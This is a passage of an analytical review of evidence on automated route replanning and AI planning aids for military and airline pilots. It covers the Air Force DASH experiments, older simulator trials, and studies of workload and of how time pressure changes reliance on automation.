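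In a second X-62 programme that ran alongside the intercepts, engineers tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Software with similar rules could check whether a proposed route avoids closed airspace or leaves enough fuel in reserve, regardless of which program computed the route.

Officials describe several of these systems as having a "human on the loop", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Conley used the phrase for people supervising an automatic transfer of data, and DARPA uses it for flights in which an AI agent controls the aircraft. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's battle-management experiments, uses it for a computer that makes and ranks all the recommendations while a person makes the final decisions. Ohlund's arrangement resembles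 consent mode, because nothing happens until the person decides. Having a pilot watch an agent fly and intervene if it makes a mistake is closer to veto mode. A crew would need to know which mode applies to a proposed route, because the mode determines what happens if they are too busy to respond.

### How fast the machines plan

The best public scores for machine-made military plans come from work on the ground. In 2025 the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Teams of programmers build AI tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a distance, try them in simulated combat. DASH 1 covered which actions were possible against a given unit, and DASH 2 which weapon system suited a given target. In DASH 3, the tools drew up whole courses of action, which for a bomber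 attack might include the approach, the timing, the refuelling and the other aircraft needed to suppress air defences.

AI tools produced plans faster than people did in DASH 2, but reports differ on how much faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the tools were about 400 times as fast per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund said that the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast in the same experiment. The two officials may have been timing different things.

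Checking can use up most of the time saved. If a battle manager needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole job takes just over ten minutes, compared with 16 for people who plan without the tools and check their work as they go. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No one could examine that many, so the tools ranked their options and often displayed reasons for the ranking. DefenseScoop reports that the reasons made battle managers more confident, which is useful only if the top-ranked options are good.

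Practice may explain some of the gains. In DASH 1, the staff worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. They would probably have been somewhat faster the second time even without AI. An experiment can separate the two effects by having half the staff start with the tools.

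### How many of the plans were usable

In DASH 2, the tools made about as many errors as people did. Henley adds in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, an official Air Force account, that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate.

Claude was more cautious and said that some of the machine-made plans weren't completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his account with the enthusiastic official press release. The two accounts are compatible, since a tool can match human accuracy and still make many mistakes if people do too.

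Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution about the comparison. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One fairly junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapon data, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The software retained everything, and the company behind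 the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them properly. In combat, a threat update may arrive in a form nobody has prepared for.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing a usable plan 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The top tool would typically score about 90% through luck alone. Luck of this size is too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect a somewhat lower score if the same tool were tested again. The other tools' scores would also be useful, because an air force cannot be sure of buying the best one.

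The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The result therefore provides little evidence on whether the tools had stopped making the kind of weather-related mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

### Who decides that a plan is usable

A score of 97% means little unless we know what counted as a usable plan. According to the invitation to software teams, which BidNet Direct reposted, the Air Force would assess the tools on decision speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. The invitation also asked how many decision opportunities the human-machine team would miss and how confident the operator would be in the result. It did not specify who would judge correctness or by what rules. Henley and Breaking Defense don't explain this either, or say whether the judges knew which plans were machine-made. Knowing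 could make judges harsher or more lenient.

A "viable" plan may also still need work before it can be used. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A battle manager with several minutes can repair such a plan, but a pilot with ten seconds has to fly it as it is or reject it.

The score also measures the tool's recommendations rather than the decisions people made with them. Suppose a tool offers 100 plans, of which 97 are sound. One battle manager rejects the three unsound plans and accepts the rest, while another rejects 20 sound plans and accepts all three unsound ones. The tool scores 97% in both cases. Measuring misuse and disuse requires separate figures for how often people accepted unsound plans and how often they rejected sound ones, which the published results of DASH 3 do not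 include.

Ten plans may not help much more than one if they all rely on the same misread missile range. A second tool from a different company would offer better protection, unless it used the same faulty data.

None of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The tools considered risk, fuel, timing and routes, so their task overlapped with route replanning. But their users were on the ground, and their own lives did not depend on the result. The simulation also did not test whether a pilot could judge a plan while flying.

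### Combining the tools

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for the tasks of DASH 1, 2 and 3 in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool's output became the next one's input, as happens inside a route replanner, so errors could build up. If three hypothetical tools were each right 90% of the time, their mistakes were independent, and any mistake ruined the plan, only about 73% of the finished plans would be sound.

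*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task. A week later, with the tools, the team completed five or six in the same time. By then it also had a week's practice, and the programmers had spent that week improving the software in response to the team's comments. Henley reports that the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week but doesn't say what share were usable. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends resembled the previous results and analysis was continuing.

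The Air Force held another DASH sprint in the summer of 2026. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy, but reports that the software now measured each trial as it ran, so operators and programmers could see a tool's effect immediately. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people must weigh one goal against another. Such problems would be more like the choice between a safer route and a faster one. They would also be harder to score, because two experienced judges could disagree about a plan's quality without either making a mistake.

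## Does automated replanning reduce workload and flying errors?

Pilots who tried automated replanning in simulators mostly reported lower workload, and in one small German trial they also made far fewer flying errors. The three closest comparisons of military cockpits with and without such aids date from 1996 to 2001 and involved 21 pilots in total. Later military research has mostly studied fighter pilots who guide drones, and some studies found that automation can leave a pilot with too little to do.

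### Faster planning in a fighter cockpit

*Mission planner evaluation in the mission reconfigurable cockpit* (Aust, 1996) compared manual and automated planning in a fighter simulator at Lockheed Martin. Nine pilots flew four part-missions against ground targets, using both planning modes. With the automated planner, they took significantly less time to plan routes to new targets and around pop-up threats. They also estimated their workload as lower and survived more of the simulated missions.

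Faster planning gives the crew more time to judge the plan. If a crew have 150 seconds, as in the earlier example, and planning takes 60 seconds by hand but 15 with software, the software leaves them 135 seconds instead of 90. At 240 metres per second, the aircraft flies almost 11 kilometres in those extra 45 seconds.

Aust fed the aircraft's position and speed into SUPPRESSOR, a separate combat simulation, which calculated how likely the aircraft was to survive. This is better evidence than a score from the planner's own threat map. It still depends on how well SUPPRESSOR represents real defences and, like Puustinen's second check, it would not reveal a misplaced missile site if both programs used the same site positions.

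Pilots in the automated mode also edited the routes the software proposed. Aust concluded that the software should offer a general solution that the pilot can adapt to the situation. The trial therefore supports using a planner when the pilot edits its routes, but it is weaker evidence for using one when the pilot has no time to do so.

### Flying errors in the German trial

Lower workload matters mainly because it should leave the crew more attention for flying. A German trial in 2001 tested this more directly by counting flying errors. Four air force pilots flew a reference cockpit and a cockpit with the Tactical Mission Management system, which used the TIMMS architecture described earlier. *Cognitive Automation for Attack Aircraft* (Schulte, 2002) describes the idea behind the system and its simulator trials.

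| Total for the four pilots | Reference cockpit | With Tactical Mission Management |
|---|---|---|
| Descents below 150 feet | 111 | 35 |
| Crashes into the ground | 3 | 0 |
| Airspace violations | 23 | 0 |

The number of low descents fell by about two thirds. They matter because an aircraft flying at 150 feet (46 metres) and 240 metres per second will reach level ground in about 11 seconds if it drifts into a one-degree descent. A pilot can easily spend that long looking at a map and working out fuel.

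The fall in airspace violations is simpler to explain: the planner can rule out closed areas, so pilots who follow its routes will stay out of them as long as the software has the right boundaries. The route search does not prevent a pilot from flying too low, so if the planner itself caused the improvement in low flying, it probably did so by freeing the pilots' attention.

One pilot, who had received shortened training, made 23 of the 35 low descents in the new cockpit. The other three averaged four each, compared with about 28 per pilot in the reference cockpit. One pilot is too few to establish that the short training was responsible, or that the system works very well for pilots who know how to use it. The same pilot may have flown lower than the others in both cockpits, in which case more training with the planner might have changed little.

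### How much can four pilots show?

If the new system made no difference, each pilot would be equally likely to do better in either cockpit, and the chance of all four doing better in the new one would be 1 in 16. Researchers commonly require a probability below 1 in 20 before they call a result significant, so even if all four pilots did better, the result would not be significant on this simple test. With Aust's nine pilots, the chance of all nine doing better would be 1 in 512.

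The test ignores the size of the differences, and the fall from 111 descents to 35 is large. But the same four people made all 111 descents, and a pilot who habitually flies low will produce many of them, so they can't be counted as independent evidence. The three crashes, all in the reference cockpit, are also weak evidence, because that would happen one time in eight if both cockpits were equally dangerous.

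If the pilots flew the reference cockpit first, practice could account for part of the improvement, as in DASH 1. Even if the order was balanced, only two pilots would have flown each sequence.

The system's designers also ran the evaluation, which could have biased the results even if they counted every crash honestly. Designers know which situations their software handles well and may choose missions that contain many of them. A trial in which the threat map misplaced several missile sites might have produced a different result from one with an accurate map.

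The trial also measured threat exposure, fuel use, workload and situation awareness, which are harder to interpret than crashes. Fuel use has to be judged against what the pilot was trying to achieve, because a safer detour may justifiably burn more. Threat exposure is a more seriously flawed measure if the experimenters score it with the same model that the planner minimises, because the planner is then almost bound to do well.

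The earlier example of detour B shows how misleading such a score could be. An experimenter who scored both routes on the planner's map would report that B reduced exposure by 60%, but with the missile site in its true position, the pilot who followed the planner faced more than four times the danger. To detect this error, the experimenter has to score the routes against the true positions in the simulation, using a model separate from the planner's.

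Despite these weaknesses, the German trial is useful evidence that a planner can help with flying as well as planning. The errors it counted actually happened in the simulator, and they decreased together. The trial is much less useful for predicting how large the benefit would be in another aircraft.

### Helicopter crews with a planning associate

The US Army's $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme included a more carefully balanced comparison. The associate was software meant to act like a capable extra crew member in an attack and scout helicopter. It merged incoming data, assessed the situation and ran six planners, one of which planned routes. Another component chose what to show on the cockpit displays. When an unexpected threat appeared, it could remove navigation symbols from the map and zoom in on the area around the threat.

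*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) reports on simulator trials in early 1998. Eight pilots in four crews trained for two weeks, averaging about 11 hours in the simulator and 14 in the classroom. Each crew then flew 14 part-missions and four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours. They flew half of these with only advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, and the other half with the associate as well. The experimenters varied the order to reduce the effect of practice.

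The average NASA-TLX workload score was 57 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46, and ratings of effort from 63 to 49. The pilots' ratings of their own performance on the same questionnaire didn't change reliably. On separate questions about particular kinds of mission, they rated themselves about half a point more effective with the associate, on a scale from 1 to 5.

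Giving both groups of missions the advanced equipment was sensible, because better equipment reduces workload by itself. In the same programme, Heers and Casper (1998) compared the advanced equipment with a more basic set in *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*. Four crews reported lower workload and better situation awareness with the advanced set, which had longer-range sensors, so crews could learn of threats sooner. If Miller had used the basic equipment for the missions without the associate, some of the associate's apparent benefit would have come from the sensors.

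The awareness result is weaker evidence than a SAGAT score would be, because the pilots rated their own awareness. These ratings were statistically related to three of the six workload scales, so a pilot who felt less rushed may have felt better informed without being so.

Miller's comparison can't isolate the effect of the route planner, because the associate also came with five other planners and the new display software. Some of the reduction in workload may have come from crews not having to search for the right display page. The software also mistakenly behaved as if the crew were reacting to a threat when they meant to continue past it, though the pilots said this happened only occasionally. All eight pilots still left every display function on throughout the full missions.

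Miller takes that as a sign of trust, but it is fairly weak evidence because pilots evaluating a system have a good reason to leave it on. Miller also worked for Honeywell, which helped to develop the associate, and his co-author worked for Boeing. They published their report before analysing the objective performance data, so it shows that the crews felt less burdened but not that they made fewer errors.

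The Army and Boeing finished the programme after six years. According to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*, they passed the results to Boeing's unmanned combat aircraft programme.

### When the fastest mode succeeds least often

The military trials compared flying with a planner to flying without one. An airline experiment also tested partial automation, and its results are less favourable to full automation. Gil, Kaber and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload*, asked pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 767 towards Reno, where mountains surround the airport. Air traffic control first offered a route that broke a weather or fuel limit. The pilots had to reject it and find one that avoided the storm and left enough fuel at the start of the approach. The analysis covered twelve pilots, who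 each used three modes.

In the manual mode, pilots picked individual waypoints, calculated the fuel and typed the route into the flight computer. The intermediate mode offered several complete routes and displayed the fuel use for each segment, but pilots had to choose a route and check the fuel. In the automatic mode, the software proposed the best route and pilots only had to verify and confirm it.

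Full automation was fastest and produced the lowest workload ratings. Pilots' heart rates also rose less above resting level than in the manual mode. Heart rate is a useful check on the ratings because pilots can't easily change it to please an experimenter.

But pilots were least likely to finish replanning before the first waypoint of the arrival when they used the automatic mode, and most likely to when they used the intermediate mode. The difference between the modes was significant only in the harder version, in which the pilots started closer to the waypoint.

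The experimenters had given each mode a different amount of room:

| Mode | Distance available, easier version | Distance available, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 80 nautical miles | 60 nautical miles |
| Intermediate | 27 nautical miles | 20 nautical miles |
| Automatic | 13 nautical miles | 10 nautical miles |

At 240 metres per second, the harder version would allow about 460 seconds in the manual mode and only 77 in the automatic one. An expert military pilot set these distances after preliminary trials, but Gil and colleagues think the expert overestimated what airline pilots with little training on the new tool could do. The low success rate therefore suggests that people can misjudge how long a crew needs to check a route, and is poor evidence that full automation produces worse routes.

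The same thing could happen in a combat aircraft. If a replanner saves a minute, someone may design the next mission to use that minute. The crew would then have no more time to think than before, even though planning was faster in every trial.

Gil and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that seems to contradict the German one. In 2009, Kaber and others had pilots prepare for a landing and then gave them a different runway. Those who had been using high-level automation reported lower workload, but they were more likely to forget critical procedures and made more errors controlling the flight path.

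Both results can be right. In the German trial, pilots without automation had to plan a route by hand while flying very low, when they had no attention to spare. In the runway experiment, the errors came after the situation changed and the pilots had to catch up with what the automation had been doing. A replanner might prevent errors while it is working but make others more likely when the crew suddenly have to take over. Testing this requires missions in which the planner fails or becomes irrelevant halfway through.

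### Too little to do

All these trials treat a lower workload score as an improvement. That is reasonable for an overloaded pilot, but a pilot with almost nothing to do may become bored and stop paying attention. Gangl encountered this problem at the Bundeswehr University in Munich (*Kooperative Führung mehrerer unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge aus einem einsitzigen Kampfflugzeug*, 2015).

Six German Air Force pilots each flew five missions in a single-seat fighter simulator, leading a team of armed drones. The pilot gave the drones a mission and decided which roles the manned and unmanned aircraft would take, and the drones then divided the tasks among themselves. An assistant in the cockpit helped the pilot coordinate with them. The pilots completed 26 of the 30 missions, and the other four failed because of software faults.

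Gangl observed that the pilots got bored on the long stretches to and from the target and began to "play around" with the new system. Eye tracking supports this, since they still gave 42% of their attention to managing the mission on the way home, when they had practically no coordination to do, compared with 59% on the way out. Gangl warns that, because of this playing around, the figures don't show how much attention the task really needed.

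They do suggest that pilots won't necessarily use freed attention as a designer hopes. On the way out, 88% of the pilots' gaze was on displays inside the cockpit. If a replanner saves a pilot 30 seconds of calculation, the pilot may spend that time looking at the terrain or exploring a menu.

The problem did not show clearly in Gangl's workload scores. The experimenters stopped each mission three times, at points where they expected low, medium and high workload, and found no notable differences in the scores. The pilots also used the NASA-TLX scale very differently. At the same point in the same mission, one pilot's score was 17 and another's was 66, so no single score separates comfortable pilots from underloaded ones.

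The pilots disliked how rigidly they had to lead the drones as a team. When a mission was not going as they wanted, or a software fault stalled it, they wanted to give an individual drone a specific task, but the system did not allow this. They could therefore have too little control in difficult periods, as well as too little to do in quiet ones.

The pilots usually turned away at once when their warning receiver detected a pop-up missile site. The drones then left the area too, and suppressed only 28% of these unexpected sites. A route replanner would also have to recalculate after such a turn.

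Gangl did not compare the system with a less automated one, so it is unclear how much of the boredom the automation caused. Long transit flights can be dull in any aircraft. Leading drones is a different job from choosing one's own route, but both combine short periods of intense work with long quiet ones. A planner that helps during the intense periods may be unnecessary the rest of the time.

### Help that depends on the situation

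Gangl called for further research on automation whose level changes with the situation. Researchers at the same university then tried an assistant with three levels of help. It could hint that a task was missing, prepare a solution for the pilot to accept (a form of consent mode), or take over the task and let the pilot reverse the decision (a form of veto mode).

*Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System in Manned Unmanned Teaming*, by Heilemann and Schulte, reports a trial in which eight German Air Force pilots tested a planning assistant. New missile sites threatened the planned route, an important target, a drone or the pilot's own aircraft. The assistant gave the same level of help throughout each mission.

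Hints increased workload when a drone or the fighter was in danger, because the pilots had to dismiss the message as well as deal with the threat. The researchers expected the two stronger forms of help to reduce workload in these cases, but found little or no effect. The pilots still liked the prepared solutions. They tended to prefer the assistant to take over when their own aircraft was in danger, although the difference was not statistically significant, but they criticised automatic takeovers when there was more time.

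When a new site threatened only the route, the mission rules told pilots to fly around it. The researchers deliberately had the assistant propose attacking the site instead. Correcting this mistake added slightly to the pilots' workload, but not enough to support the researchers' prediction of an increase. This suggests that pilots can reject a wrong proposal with little extra work when they have a clear rule to judge it by. A route with a hidden flaw would be harder to reject.

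The workload comparisons relied partly on the pilots' imagination, because the pilots watched replays after each mission and rated every situation both with and without the assistant's help. The level of help stayed fixed within each mission, so the trial showed which level pilots wanted in each situation but did not test whether software can choose the level correctly by itself.

To do that, the software needs a way to measure how the pilot is coping. Schwerd and Schulte (2022), in *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, used eye tracking to estimate what a pilot had noticed and issued alerts about what the pilot seemed to have missed. Three pilots rated the method positively in realistic tasks, but it didn't help when they wanted to concentrate on one task. Eye tracking doesn't show whether a pilot who ignores the map for 20 seconds has forgotten it or has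 decided that flying past a ridge matters more.

Eye trackers also sometimes fail to detect the eyes. In Gangl's trial they captured usable data 73% of the time on average, and only 49% in the worst case. Newer equipment may do better, but an assistant would still need to handle missing data without treating every gap as inattention, or it would interrupt pilots who had only turned their heads.

Much of this German evidence involves one researcher, Axel Schulte, who wrote the paper on the 2001 system, was an examiner of Gangl's thesis and co-wrote the two studies of adaptive help. The group has reported results that went against its own designs, which makes its work more credible, but a trial by people with no stake in the approach would still be valuable.

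### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has focused on measuring workload and dividing tasks between pilots and software. Sammito, Hamann and colleagues (2025), in *Psychophysiological measurements of mental workload for military pilots*, used a simulator to study body signals as a possible basis for adaptive automation in future fighters. Such signals could let a software assistant measure workload without interrupting the pilot with a questionnaire. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, designed a display for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit, but the design alone can't show whether the display reduces workload.

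The larger trials are coming from civil aviation. In July, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) described a simulator study of how different levels of automation affect workload and decisions. Initial results suggested that a display for sharing tasks between pilot and software could be a valuable aid if pilots could use it flexibly. The Munich pilots similarly wanted different help at different times.

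That autumn, 21 commercial pilots tried a digital assistant in another simulator study, which DLR (2025) announced in November. Researchers studied how the assistant affects workload and situation awareness in different phases of flight. The study had as many pilots as the cockpit trials of 1996, 1998 and 2001 combined, but its pilots did not have to fly around a missile site.

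## How does time pressure change the use of a proposed route?

People with less time tend to rely more on a machine's proposals, which improves their results if the proposals are usually good and worsens them otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks at computer screens, and much of it dates from 2002 to 2013. Two experiments from 2026 had similar results, but they concern drone images and pathology.

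### Repairing a route against the clock

Two MIT experiments come closest to a crew's situation. In *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task*, Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002) gave subjects a route on a flat map and then suddenly changed the map. The subjects had to move the waypoints before a deadline so that the route avoided threat areas and reached the targets on time with enough fuel. Once they had done that, they could improve their score by spending less time in hazard zones and arriving closer to the planned time.

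The software gave one of four levels of help. At the lowest level it suggested nothing. At the two partial levels it suggested a route that either reduced exposure to hazards or met the time and fuel limits, but not both. At the fully automated level the route did both, though better routes existed. Each experiment used four deadlines, between 20 and 55 seconds in one and between 20 and 125 seconds in the other.

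Full automation had its clearest advantage at deadlines under 30 seconds, and the differences between the levels of automation shrank as the deadlines grew longer. We would expect this if people can make good routes but make them slowly. Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, mention a study in which even expert maritime planners took minutes over a simple path problem that an algorithm solved in seconds. In an invented example where lower scores are better, the software's route scores 65 after both 20 seconds and two minutes. A person's own route might score 100 after 20 seconds, which is much worse than the software's, and 60 after two minutes, which is slightly better.

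With a deadline of around one minute, people did worse with more automation, contrary to the trend. A minute may be long enough to make a better route by hand, so a person who keeps the suggested route ends up with a worse one. But a dip at one deadline out of six could also be chance.

If the general trend holds in the cockpit, how much a replanner helps depends on how long pilots have to decide, so no single figure can summarize its benefit. A trial that gives pilots two minutes for each decision could show almost no benefit from software that would help them greatly if they had only 20 seconds.

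### Why half a solution can be worse than none

Partial automation produced more routing errors than either full automation or no automation. This is surprising because a suggested route that meets half the requirements should leave less work than planning from scratch.

One possible explanation is that people broke requirements the software's route already met while fixing those it didn't. Suppose the software suggests a route that arrives with 10 seconds to spare but crosses a hazard zone. The subject moves a waypoint to avoid the zone, which adds 4 kilometres. At 240 metres per second, that takes about 17 seconds, so the aircraft arrives about 7 seconds late. Someone drawing the route from scratch might have kept both the hazard zone and the arrival time in mind.

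People may instead have mistaken the suggestion for a complete solution and not looked for the missing part. Or they may have run out of time because they had to work out what the software had done before they could fix the suggestion.

All of these explanations fit a count of errors, but the kinds of errors and the deadlines at which they occur would distinguish them. If people undo the software's work, they would break limits that the suggested route met. If they mistake the suggestion for a complete solution, they would break limits that the software did not account for. If lost time is the cause, errors should be most common at the shortest deadlines.

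The subjects' behaviour with full automation gives some indirect support to the idea that they trusted partial suggestions too much. They were reluctant to change a fully automated route even when they could have improved it a lot, and they may also have been reluctant to change an incomplete one.

An experiment by Chen and Pritchett in 2001 supports the explanation that partial help adds work. Pilots diverting in a simulated emergency did worst with a planning aid that had no route loaded. They did better with paper charts, and better still when they adopted a route the aid had ready, although the difference between charts and the ready route was not significant. The pilots who did worst had no suggested route to trust too much, so the effort of using the aid is a more likely cause. In another MIT experiment, *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*,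 people managing several drones also did worst with a middle level of help, because its display led them to try to perfect every drone's schedule at once.

By contrast, the airline pilots in Gil and colleagues' experiment were most likely to finish in time with the intermediate mode, in which they chose between complete routes. The MIT software offered one route that met only some of the requirements. Both designs are partial automation, but choosing between complete routes is probably much easier than revising one to meet the remaining requirements. A replanner that avoids the missile site but leaves the crew to adjust the route for fuel would repeat the MIT design.

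### Leaving the machine's route alone

Cummings, Marquez and Roy cite the 2002 experiments, along with two others, as evidence that people become complacent and rely too much on automation when they take no part in making the route. The subjects did change fully automated routes less often. But leaving a valid route alone may be sensible with 20 seconds left, because a hurried change can break the fuel limit, though it is harder to defend with 125 seconds left.

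The fully automated routes also met all the limits, so a subject who accepted one lost some points but did not fly into a threat area. The experiments therefore show that people miss improvements to a sound route, but they did not test whether people under pressure accept a dangerous one. Separate experiments on automation bias address that question.

### Calling for help under pressure

In the MIT route task, the software's suggestion was already on the screen. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, another group at MIT, studied whether people under time pressure ask for help when it isn't given automatically. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, matched missiles on ships to planned missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment. Within those requirements, participants tried to cover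 the most important missions, use the missiles most likely to hit, and favour ships due back in port soonest. At any point they could ask the software for a complete set of matches, which always met the requirements but usually wasn't the best.

Everyone had five minutes. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

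Under time pressure, participants had twice the odds of calling the software more often. This is a smaller increase than doubling the probability. If 40% of people would normally call it at least once, doubling the odds raises that to 57%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.42 times the odds.

The number of calls didn't differ significantly between the two versions before the new orders arrived, so the extra calls were probably a response to the change. But the change both shortened the time and gave people a second problem to solve, which could lead them to call the software again even without a deadline. Separating these two effects would have required a version in which the priorities reversed but participants still had plenty of time.

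Boussemart and colleagues also tested whether time pressure changed people's strategy. They counted how often people used three common sequences of actions, such as browsing the missiles, evaluating one and selecting it. Together, the three sequences made up about 85% of what people did. The counts did not change significantly under pressure, and neither did the quality of the plans. But with 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

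In interviews afterwards, several people said that they should have used the software after the priorities changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Pressure can evidently stop people from using automation as well as push them towards it. This is a reason for a replanner to display its proposed route without waiting for a request.

Some participants refused to use the software because they didn't know how it worked and the experimenters had told them its answers were not the best. They seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed, since they had to rebuild a carefully optimised plan by hand. The participant with the best score under pressure considered the software good enough. He ran it after the new orders arrived, then changed the assignments of one pair of missiles. Aust's fighter pilots also edited the routes their planner proposed, so making a small correction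 to a machine-made plan may often be a good use of limited time.

### Airline pilots and a ranked list

Experienced pilots do not always take an automated aid's top-ranked option, even in an emergency. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues tested an aid at Georgia Tech that listed possible landing sites, best first, in an emergency such as an engine failure or a stuck rudder. Eight airline pilots, averaging about 8,200 flight hours, each played the first officer in eight emergencies, choosing a landing site while the captain flew.

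One veteran pilot had scored the listed sites in advance, with unlimited time. The experimenters judged participants against the same ranking, so always picking the top site would have given a perfect result. The pilots picked it in 58% of the runs.

The pilots may have underused a good aid, but they may also have had good reasons to disagree with its ranking. Only one of the eight chose the top-ranked site when there was a fire on board. One pilot said that in an emergency as serious as a fire, only the nearest runway matters. A pilot who believes that will reject a ranking that gives weight to medical services and runway length, much as a crew might reject a route because they disagree with how the replanner weights its criteria. The experiment cannot show who was right, because a single expert set the standard.

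Taking longer did not lead to better choices. The pilots took 110 seconds on average to choose a site, and those who chose a lower-ranked one tended to take slightly longer, although this relationship was not significant. Hard scenarios probably caused both the delay and the poorer choices. Pilots who looked up details of more sites took much longer and reported higher workload, but did not choose significantly better sites.

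The pilots also took about 125 seconds in emergencies they had never trained for, such as a stuck rudder, compared with 95 in familiar ones. If the same is true of replanning, designers who time crews on well-practised threats will underestimate how long crews need for unfamiliar ones.

Watts and colleagues suggest that automation may help less when time pressure eases, as Johnson and colleagues found. The Watts study could not test this, because every pilot had the aid and the study did not compare different deadlines. It compared two versions of the aid, one with a dial for hiding unsuitable types of landing site. Pilots chose one of the top two sites in 84% of runs with the dial and 66% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

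### When hurrying helps

A deadline could improve people's results by discouraging them from second-guessing good advice that they might reject if they had more time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that time pressure made people depend more on an automated aid in a simulated task of spotting targets from a drone. Their results improved when the aid was highly reliable and got worse when it was not.

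According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and scored lower than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and matched or beat its score.

Accepting more advice when hurried can help or harm. In an invented example, a person with plenty of time rejects 15% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. In a hurry, the person rejects only 5% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. The task has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

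| Aid's accuracy | Person's accuracy with plenty of time | Person's accuracy in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 91% |
| 60% | 75% | 65% |

Hurrying helps this person when the aid is right more than 80% of the time. Below that, careful checking would fix more mistakes than it would introduce.

The 2013 experiment also varied the difficulty of the search, and time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. People can judge easy targets well without the aid, so they have less to gain from following it. Replanning has both easy and hard parts. A crew can quickly see whether a proposed route crosses a threat symbol, but they can hardly judge in their heads whether it is the best compromise between fuel and danger. A deadline may do little harm if it only stops them from second-guessing the compromise, but it could be fatal if it stops them from looking at the threat symbols.

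*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) attributes the extra reliance to a shift from deliberate to intuitive decisions. Under stress, people have less attention left for working out whether to rely on the machine. If so, they rely on it more without judging that it is good, and will also rely more on bad aids, as Rice and colleagues found.

The effect also appears with recent AI, though it can be small. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants moved towards an AI's advice on pathology images. Their average reliance score rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. Participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Experienced pilots may therefore be less swayed by advice than the students in many laboratory studies, which helps only when the advice is wrong.

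### Fast advice or accurate advice

A replanner can often answer sooner if it searches less thoroughly, so designers have to decide whether crews are better off getting a route sooner or getting a better one. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) compared faster advice with more accurate advice in a much simpler task. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. One AI coloured a marker on the object instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

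| | Instant AI | Delayed AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's overall accuracy, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

The delayed AI gave better results overall, even though it used up much of the available time. People with the instant AI scored about one percentage point higher than the AI would have alone, but people with the delayed AI scored almost three points lower than it would have alone, so they would have done better to copy it every time.

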